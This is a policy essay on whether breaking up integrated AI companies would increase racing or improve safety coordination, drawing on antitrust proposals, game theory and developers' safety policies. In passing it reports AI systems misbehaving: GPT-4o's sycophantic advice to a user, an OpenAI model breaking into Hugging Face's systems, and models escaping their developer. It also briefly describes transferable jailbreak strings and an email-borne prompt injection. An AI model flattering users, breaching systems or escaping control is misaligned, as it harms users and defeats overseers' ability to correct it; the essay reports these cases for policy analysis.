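# Effects of breaking up integrated AI companies on racing and safety coordination

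## What it would mean to break up an integrated AI company

An integrated AI company develops frontier AI models and also owns another part of the business around them, such as chips, cloud computing or mass-market products. Frontier models are those at or near the highest current level of capability. Google is the clearest example. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and puts them into a search engine that billions of people use. Breaking up such a company means placing some of these businesses under different owners.

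Competition scholars have wanted to break up large technology companies for years, chiefly because of prices, privacy and conflicts of interest. In AI, who owns what may also affect how much a company tests a model before releasing it and how easily rivals can agree on precautions.

### The layers and their owners

The bottom layer of the AI business is chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, though several of its customers now design their own as well. Cloud companies fill data centers with chips and rent out time on them. Training a frontier model means fitting it to enormous amounts of text, code and images. This takes tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, so a developer without data centers has to rent. The trained models are the next layer, and the best known are GPT, Claude and Gemini. The top layer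 is the products through which people use the models, from chatbots to office software and phones.

| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centers | Models | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own | Google Cloud | Gemini; a stake in Anthropic | Search, YouTube, Android |
| Microsoft | Designs its own | Azure | MAI; a stake in OpenAI | Windows, Office |
| Amazon | Designs its own | Amazon Web Services | Nova; stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI | Online shop, Alexa |
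| Meta | Designs some | Its own data centers | Its own models | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| SpaceX | Buys most | Its own data centers | Grok, through xAI | X, Starlink |
| Nvidia | Leading designer | Shares in some cloud companies | Open models; stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Sells mainly to businesses |
| OpenAI | Works with Broadcom on its own | Rents most | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Rents | Rents most | Claude | Claude apps, Claude Code |

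Meta counts as integrated, and so does SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, according to Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. Both train models, but businesses mostly buy from other developers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90 percent of enterprise spending on models at the end of 2025. Much of Microsoft's and Amazon's influence at the frontier comes from their shares in other companies' laboratories.

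When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google held 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all. Nvidia committed $10 billion to a share sale alongside the offering (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026).

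Microsoft is the largest shareholder in OpenAI among cloud companies. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts its stake at 27 percent, just above the 26 percent held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board. Both figures may now be somewhat high because OpenAI has been selling new shares. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon got roughly 5 percent for its investment, according to a Financial Times report that Insider Monkey relayed in *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

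OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless count as independent developers here because their main business is developing models and they rent most of their computing. Their independence is limited, though. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through cloud companies' marketplaces, and the cloud companies keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Anthropic also warned that they might put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its operations that would help their competing models.

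Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) found in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox.

The cloud companies have no votes at Anthropic because its strategic partners receive a non-voting class of stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. So if a law made Amazon and Google sell their shares, control of Anthropic would hardly change. The sale would end a conflict of interest over profits, but the rental contracts and marketplace fees would continue unless the law also covered them.

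### Vertical, horizontal, and less than either

Vertical separation is a rule or order that puts different layers under different owners. For example, if Amazon had to sell either Amazon Web Services or its Nova models, that would separate cloud from models. A legislator could also separate chips from cloud, or models from products, and the choice would affect companies differently. Separating models from products would hit Meta hard but do little to a cloud company that sells mostly to other businesses.

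Horizontal breakup splits one business into several that compete in the same layer. For example, an order could divide Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains Gemini, into two companies with rival models. The aim would be to create another developer. Vertical separation changes a developer's owner and its supply of money and chips, but doesn't necessarily increase the number of companies at the frontier. The main American proposals of late 2026 are vertical.

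Milder remedies regulate a company's conduct without changing who owns it. The usual one is an access duty, which requires a company to sell rivals something they need on fair terms. Such a duty would target, for example, a dominant cloud provider that favored its own AI products through prices, early access to computing or bundling. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, raising this concern.

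The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, favors a rule for companies that sell access to their models while competing with the buyers. The rule would bar them from discriminating unreasonably between customers in similar positions. The problem has already arisen. Brookings recounts that Anthropic cut off a coding startup in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it, and in January 2026 blocked xAI from using Claude. Brookings, which counts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors, endorses the Vanderbilt rule but sees no reason to ban model developers from making applications, because their skills benefit customers. Applied to the cloud, the same principle would require a company like Google to rent computing to rival developers on the same terms it gives other customers. Google would keep both its cloud business and its AI models, so it would still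 have reasons to favor Gemini, and a regulator would have to detect when it did.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

The most far-reaching proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district contains Amazon's headquarters. On October 1, 2026, she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, but she has not yet introduced a bill. AI companies would need a federal charter to operate, as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on smaller companies. Every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. All the frontier developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so each would need approval from Congress.

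Under the separation rule, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Companies with a charter also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking, pharmaceuticals or some other sectors. The framework would prohibit cross-equity stakes, shared executive boards and exclusive bundling deals between companies. Firms that used a dominant position to suppress competitors could also face separation orders.

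Safety requirements would accompany the separation. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility and obtain federal approval. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and companies would have to maintain the means to carry it out. Each company would employ an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Boards would include a technical safety specialist and representatives of labor and the public interest.

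At a December 1 event in Washington about AI in the next Congress, Jayapal was asked whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). The title refers to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929. The comparison is loose, because that law was largely meant to protect depositors' money from the risks of the securities business, while Jayapal's stated aim is to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them.

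Amazon would probably find it easy to choose its cloud over its Nova models. The cloud is a vastly bigger business, and under the framework's ban on retail, keeping Nova would also mean giving up the online shop. Selling Nova would probably not be enough, because the ban on cross-equity stakes also appears to cover Amazon's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use models from several developers, could count as infrastructure or as an AI system, and a great deal of money depends on how it is classified.

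The framework does not settle such cases, and it does not define "AI company" either. If the term covers owners of infrastructure, Amazon could not own both its cloud business and its online store, which goes well beyond the choice Jayapal described. If "infrastructure" includes data centers that a developer builds for its own use, Meta and SpaceX would have to rent data centers instead of owning them, and OpenAI and Anthropic could never switch from renting to owning. Google's position is clearer, since it would have to separate Gemini from both its cloud business and its search engine.

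Jayapal presents her framework as a safety measure as much as a competition measure. Her press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes the billionaires and tech giants in charge of AI as "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom." In an op-ed for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she traces the risks of AI to market structure, surveillance and the profit motive, and predicts that breaking Big Tech's grip would let "alternative responsible AI models" emerge. She gives no reason there to think that the newcomers would be careful voluntarily, so the government tests would have to ensure that they were. This makes it hard to say how much of the promised safety would come from separation and how much from a legal minimum of testing, which Congress could impose without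 breaking up any company.

### Other proposals, and the courts

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in the technology industry, suggests several ways to separate AI businesses in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, or make the largest technology companies divest their cloud businesses. They might also bar model companies from other AI-related markets, or chip designers from investing in AI developers.

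These measures would affect quite different companies. A bar on model companies entering neighboring markets could force OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some of their own applications, although neither is integrated. A ban on investment by chip designers would have stopped Nvidia from investing $30 billion in OpenAI. Google could comply with an order to divest its cloud and still own both Gemini and the search engine that distributes it. AI Now also proposes closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and fixed rules against companies favoring their own products. Its proposal does not include government safety tests, so it is closer to a pure breakup than the other proposal is.

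Companies, meanwhile, are still integrating. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is making inquiries about the deal and that European regulators are looking at Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open to other chipmakers.

Two American federal judges have found Google, the company that comes closest to owning every layer, to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither has ordered a breakup. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton said this was partly because the government's lawyers had no good answer when Google argued that its infrastructure was nearly impossible to take apart. Google would probably make the same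 argument about Gemini and the cloud it runs on. The Justice Department also proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but later dropped the idea, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

Critics who oppose a breakup on safety grounds fear racing, in which companies develop or release AI faster and spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. They expect a breakup to produce more independent developers, reduce testing and make agreements harder to reach. Supporters answer that the large integrated companies are already racing, and that their size and hold on everyday products make them more dangerous and harder to oversee than separate companies would be.

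## The case that more independent developers means more racing

Competition usually pushes companies to offer something better or cheaper. Those who fear racing think safety is partly an exception, because much safety work takes a developer's money and time without giving it anything to sell. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models more closely for signs of dangerous behavior during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the models themselves. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing to get ahead.

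### A collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worked out this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three were at OpenAI. They assume that a company gains more from finishing first than second, and more from second than third. Responsible development means testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes resources that could have gone into speed. A company that cuts back on this work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order but with riskier systems. The cuts could continue until even the winner barely benefits.

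Economists call this a collective action problem, in which every participant would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Price wars have the same structure but benefit customers, whereas the public bears much of the harm from cuts to safety.

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers' reactions make an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the victims of an accident may not be customers, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

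Their model has two companies, each of which either maintains an acceptable level of safety work or doesn't. They use letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are the first company's payoffs, invented for illustration.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company cuts safety** | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, because its payoff rises from 3 to 4 if the rival is careful and from 0 to 1 if the rival also cuts safety. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut safety and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Now suppose that fines reduce the payoff from being the only careless company from 4 to 2.5. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above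 two-thirds. The fines therefore make cooperation possible, but only between companies that trust each other that much.

Besides trust, the paper lists four things that make cooperation more attractive: a bigger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a bigger loss when nobody is careful. The number of companies is not on the list. The paper instead emphasizes how close the leaders are. When two developers are almost level, skipping a month of tests may decide who is first, so each is more tempted to skip them and less confident that the other won't. A developer with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

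The number of developers can still matter because it affects how much each can trust the others. Suppose one careless rival is enough to spoil cooperation, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful. A company with three rivals can be 73 percent sure that all of them will be careful, which is above the two-thirds it needs to keep cooperating. With a fourth, equally careful rival, the figure falls to just under 66 percent, and the company does better by cutting safety. Real developers watch and copy one another, so their choices aren't independent, and the effect could be smaller or larger.

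The paper qualifies this argument. Being first may not be worth much, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats has to expect retaliation, which makes cooperation easier than in a game played once. The paper doesn't treat monopoly as the solution either, because a company that could keep all rivals out would probably lose some of its commercial reasons to be careful.

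If close rivals drive racing, a breakup's effect depends on whether it leaves more or fewer of them. Dividing Google DeepMind into two equal laboratories would create two closely matched competitors, which would be expected to increase racing. If it were sold whole, it might lose its privileged access to Google's chips. If it then fell behind, the remaining leaders would have one fewer close rival, so a breakup that damages a developer could reduce racing.

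### When competition makes a product worse

Some competition scholars also doubt that more rivals always help. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* describes "toxic competition", which can arise when companies make money in ways that hurt the people they serve. Its main example is advertising based on people's behavior. According to the British competition authority, publishers that refuse to use it earn around 70 percent less advertising revenue. A company that would prefer to respect its users' privacy therefore has to track them or lose out to companies that do. In such a market, another TikTok would be one more company competing to hold people's attention and collect their data.

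The article predicts that AI will make this worse, since better models can profile and manipulate people more precisely. It also describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model encouraged one user to stop taking an anti-anxiety drug and to take more ketamine. OpenAI called such behavior a blind spot, so it may have been more a mistake than a calculated attempt to please users. Still, a company that competes for people's time has less reason to look for this kind of mistake.

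All of this concerns privacy, manipulation and disinformation. Whether it carries over to catastrophic risks depends on which failures customers notice and care about. A business won't keep buying an AI agent that deletes its files, so competition should make agents more reliable in that respect. The same business has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition is most likely to weaken safety work that customers have little reason to pay for.

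The article's remedy is privacy law strong enough that companies compete to treat users better, not protection for Google or Meta from new rivals. Askell and colleagues' comparison with drugs also supports a minimum standard that binds everyone. So a person can accept that competition erodes safety and still favor a breakup, provided the law sets the minimum first.

### The argument over Google DeepMind

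Early in 2024, people worried about AI risk argued online over a proposal that regulators should review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and consider undoing it. Its arguments were mostly about market dominance, tax, privacy and national security, but several of the replies were about racing.

One critic objected that if a regulator separated DeepMind from Google, Google would build another laboratory, leaving two competitors instead of one. Google had run two leading laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in 2023, less than a year before the objection was made. The critic thought it could rebuild Brain. The critic also expected antitrust action to make cooperation harder in general, because once the government had destroyed billions of dollars of a company's value over competition, executives would be afraid even to meet rivals to discuss slowing down.

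Another objection was that a laboratory split off from Google would need products to sell, and the obvious ones, such as military and business tools, might also be the riskier ones. Inside Google, it could rely on advertising revenue, gradually improve search and phones, and publish abstract research that made the company look good. Monopolies are often complacent about using their own research, which is bad for consumers but might be good for safety.

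Supporters of a breakup gave nearly the opposite account of the parent companies. They argued that Google, Microsoft and Amazon probably care less about AI risk than the people who build the models, and push their laboratories to go faster. They also argued that DeepMind and OpenAI could reach an agreement more easily than Google and Microsoft could. One supporter thought a separation would slow DeepMind down by making large training runs more expensive. Another argument was that a breakup might slow the industry for a few years, then speed it up once there was more competition. In that case, anyone who expects dangerous systems soon should care mostly about the slowdown.

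The description of Google as complacent is out of date. Despite its advertising revenue, Google put AI-written summaries into its search results in 2024 and added a conversational search mode in 2025 to compete with ChatGPT, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's article. The argument about revenue has held up better. Anthropic has no search business to fund it, so it has to earn or raise the money for its computing contracts with Google and Amazon. A separated DeepMind would probably sign similar contracts, and a delayed release would then hurt it more than it hurts Google now.

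### Rivals in the developers' own safety policies

The most direct evidence for the racing view comes from the rules developers set for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models become capable of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the "Critical" level when it introduces a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must also have them during development for a Critical one.

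The April 2025 version includes an exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of danger if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework includes the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

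The official reason for the exception is that safeguards achieve less once a rival sells the same capability without them, not that OpenAI might lose customers. A terrorist whom ChatGPT turns away can go to the rival's model. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, but much less for a model that might itself act against its developer's wishes, because a dangerous model at one company doesn't make another company's model any less dangerous. The exception covers both cases, although the condition about overall risk ought to rule out relaxing safeguards in most instances of the second.

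If OpenAI used the exception, the least careful frontier developer would in effect set the standard, and OpenAI would only have to stay somewhat above it. Each additional developer makes it more likely that somebody releases a dangerous system without protection. But a spin-off would matter only if its model reached the High level, and the careless developer could just as well be an integrated company, or a Chinese one that an American breakup couldn't reach.

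In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). In August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

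Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The current version, 3.4, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

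Anthropic's change is better evidence than OpenAI's exception, because Anthropic gave up a promise and named competition as a reason. But this is the company's own explanation, and a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has an incentive to blame its rivals. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a similar suspicion from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

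Both companies have also slowed down when their policies might have given them an excuse not to. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on hold. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The racing view would predict that independent developers like these, with close rivals and enormous bills, would find it very hard to pause. The pauses have limits, though, since OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after describing its pause, and a company can keep training models while it holds back general releases.

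### From a breakup to more risk

The argument counts against a breakup only if two further claims hold. The first is that a breakup adds frontier developers. Selling DeepMind whole would add one only if Google then built a replacement, which a one-time order would permit. A lasting ban like the one in Jayapal's framework would prevent that for as long as Google kept its cloud business. The possibility that Google would build a second laboratory is therefore a better objection to a one-time order than to a lasting ban. A horizontal breakup would add a developer only if both halves could still afford to train frontier models.

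The second step in the argument is that additional developers increase the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a race between two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and called neither responsible. If two close rivals are enough to produce most of the pressure, another developer may add little, and researchers use formal models of AI races to estimate how much. For the argument to hold, a laboratory separated from Google would also have to be more hurried or less careful than it was inside the company, where it was already under pressure to catch up with ChatGPT and supply Google with products.

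## The case that large integrated companies are the greater hazard

Barry Lynn runs the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies. He said in the institute's statement *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that the most effective way to protect democracy was to "use antimonopoly law to restructure these corporations and regulate their behavior". In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *From King James to Google*, he compared Google and Amazon with James I of England, who boasted that he could make and unmake his subjects. Lynn thinks the companies have a similar power over everyone who needs them to reach customers.

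The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* applies this argument to AI, arguing that nobody will be able to hold the industry accountable "unless we contend with the power vested in these firms". Pramila Jayapal wants to separate AI companies from the technology giants so that AI "isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses", as her press release puts it.

Much of this case is about democracy and fair markets. The part about safety makes claims about money, reach, dependence and political influence, and there is some evidence for these in the AI industry's own record. The claim that separate companies would be easier to oversee rests mainly on analogies with telephones and aircraft. Even sympathetic researchers have concentrated on other matters. Jack Corrigan, who studies competition at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote a report on innovation,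 resilience and governance. He says in The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that the report focused heavily on innovation because there is a lot of good research on it.

### Profits from other businesses

In *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, Corrigan (2025) argues that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft became leaders in AI by using cash and technical assets from their other businesses. They also used their computing infrastructure to gain stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, the old monopolies are funding the race, including much of the independent developers' participation.

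The size of Amazon's investment in OpenAI is strong evidence that the money flows this way. A breakup might not stop it, because Amazon could sell its Nova models and still invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes would slow the race more than selling Nova would, because it would cut off that funding. But other investors might replace Amazon, and Anthropic's stock market listing gave it another way to raise money.

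Campaigners also make a contrary claim, that dominant technology companies are less innovative than startups. Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) attributes this to bureaucracy, which discourages the companies from taking risks, and to their buying up promising rivals. Corrigan suggests that if a few rich companies had not dominated American AI, the efficient training methods of the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have emerged in the United States.

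If monopolies hold innovation back, a breakup should speed up AI progress, which is what people worried about racing fear. Perhaps a breakup could still help, because monopolies spend their profits on ever larger models while startups would look for cleverer and safer methods. But a cleverer method usually makes a powerful model cheaper to build, and it isn't necessarily safer. Someone who wants a breakup in order to slow AI down shouldn't also rely on the claim that monopolies hold innovation back.

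### One flaw, a billion users

Integrated companies own many of the products through which people use AI, such as phones, browsers and office software, so they can put a new model in front of people who never chose it. Google launched AI-written search summaries in the United States in May 2024, and within days one of them advised a user to put glue on pizza. Google quickly restricted the feature. The harm was small, but mistakes can spread quickly when a feature is on by default.

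A worse flaw could spread in the same way. Suppose an AI assistant can read a person's email and follows instructions that a criminal has hidden in a message. The criminal has to find people who use the assistant if it is an optional product, but almost any message will reach a victim if it comes switched on with a billion phones. Product divisions may also push for an early release, which would leave less time to find the flaw.

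Yet a developer can reach this many people without owning a phone or a search engine. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT, through which it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Jayapal's leading example, in her op-ed for The Capitol Forum, also involves ChatGPT. She describes Sam, a 19-year-old who died after asking the chatbot how to use drugs responsibly. She writes that it gave him false and dangerous medical information and didn't alert the authorities when he said he had trouble breathing. OpenAI is an independent developer, so separating infrastructure from AI systems would not have changed who made ChatGPT or why.

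Separation would reduce the number of people who get a model by default, provided the law also covered contracts for default placement. Google has paid Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, and a separate Gemini company could pay to be the default model on Android. Jayapal's ban on exclusive bundling deals might prevent some of these arrangements, but a nonexclusive deal could still put one model on most phones.

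### Dependence on the same few systems

The Open Markets Institute warns in its submission that having hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on a handful of companies creates single points of failure and leaves "entire societies vulnerable to foreign attacks." Corrigan calls the problem a digital monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of genetically identical plants.

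Computing has already had failures of this kind. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike was an independent specialist that didn't own an operating system or a cloud, so the damage came from its market share rather than from integration.

Dividing the market can make it less likely that every user loses service at once. Suppose every model has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that disables all the hospitals using it. If all hospitals use one model, the chance that they all fail is 1 percent. If half switch to a second model and the faults are independent, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least half of them fail rises from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. Most people would accept this trade-off, since ambulances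 can take patients to the hospitals that still work.

The tradeoff looks much worse for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A single failure at either developer might harm everyone, and going from one developer to two raises the yearly chance of a failure from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. This difference explains part of the disagreement about breakups. Antimonopoly campaigners are mostly thinking of outages, manipulation and surveillance, which do less harm when each company can affect fewer people. Their opponents are thinking of disasters that a single careless developer could cause.

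Faults in different models are also not fully independent. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to find strings of text that made them answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Having a second developer therefore gave some protection, but less than it would have if faults were independent, and the amount depended on the developer.

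Vertical separation would do little to reduce dependence on the large cloud providers. According to the Open Markets submission, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together had two-thirds of the world's cloud market. If each sold off its AI models, the three clouds would be just as large, and a fault in one would still take down thousands of businesses. The institute's other proposals address this more directly. It wants the government to regulate cloud computing as a public utility and build public computing capacity, as well as rules that make it easier to move data between models.

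### Lobbying and election spending

Corrigan expects powerful incumbents to gain "greater leeway to shape, block, or fight regulations." Jayapal says in her press release that technology lobbyists block regulation by dividing people with different complaints, such as parents and workers, into separate campaigns for separate bills, and then stalling the bills one at a time. This is one reason her framework puts everything into a single charter.

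The largest companies spend far more on lobbying. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, according to federal disclosures, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's figure covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety, so only part of it went to AI.

Election money doesn't come only from large integrated companies. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta had put $65 million into its own political groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures cover only the early part of the 2026 midterm campaign, but they show that a company doesn't need a cloud business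 or a search engine to have political influence. Investors and executives can supply the money, and they don't all want the same laws.

Influence over the rules themselves is harder to prove. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. The industry lobbied against the act but couldn't block it. It did shape the final law, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

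Congress had a similar argument in 2026 over a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the bill would override state laws on model development for three years, require independent safety audits and incident reporting, and protect whistleblowers. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the consumer group Public Citizen called it a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating." But even if the companies welcome the bill, that doesn't show they wrote it, and it would also place new duties on them.

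Antimonopoly groups are just as suspicious of independent developers. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, commenting on a policy essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called OpenAI "a private company that is trying to advocate for policies for its own benefit" (AI Now Institute, *Press Archives*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

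A breakup might still weaken the industry's influence by giving companies different interests. A cloud company with no models of its own has less to lose from strict model testing and might even support it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organize more easily because each member gets a large share of the benefit. By that logic, a larger number of companies should find it harder to lobby together, though a few rich donors can overcome this difficulty, as Leading the Future shows.

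### Whether size defeats oversight

Google lost two antitrust cases, but neither led to a breakup. Lynn told Hendrix in October 2026 that the judges' restraint was cowardice. He said each judge had to decide alone what to do with an enormous corporation, while surrounded by an "echo chamber" that Google had created. Mihir Kshirsagar blames the government's weak answers to Google's technical arguments. If he is right, hiring good engineers could have corrected much of the imbalance.

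Lynn said that years of litigation had kept Google from making disruptive takeovers, and he compared the company to Gulliver tied down by the Lilliputians. That is a real restraint, although it took about a decade of work and didn't produce the remedy he wanted.

Meta provides a second test. In August 2026, prosecutors from 47 states announced a settlement with the company over accusations that it knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. According to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Meta will pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion and change its products for underage users. The upper figure is roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, said in the same piece that fines and lawsuits after the harm are not enough, and asked for "rules that go to the root cause of the business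 model".

So size has delayed and weakened oversight but hasn't prevented it. Delay matters more in AI than in advertising, since no fine can undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for testing before release. It would be an argument for breakup if smaller companies were easier to control, but there is little evidence on whether they are. Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* recounts how internet platforms became dominant and then pushed the costs of misinformation and lost privacy onto the public. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, say that worries about bias and privacy in AI might partly result from market structure. Neither claim is about a model that escapes its developer's control.

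That kind of incident has happened at an independent developer, OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped. Days later, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

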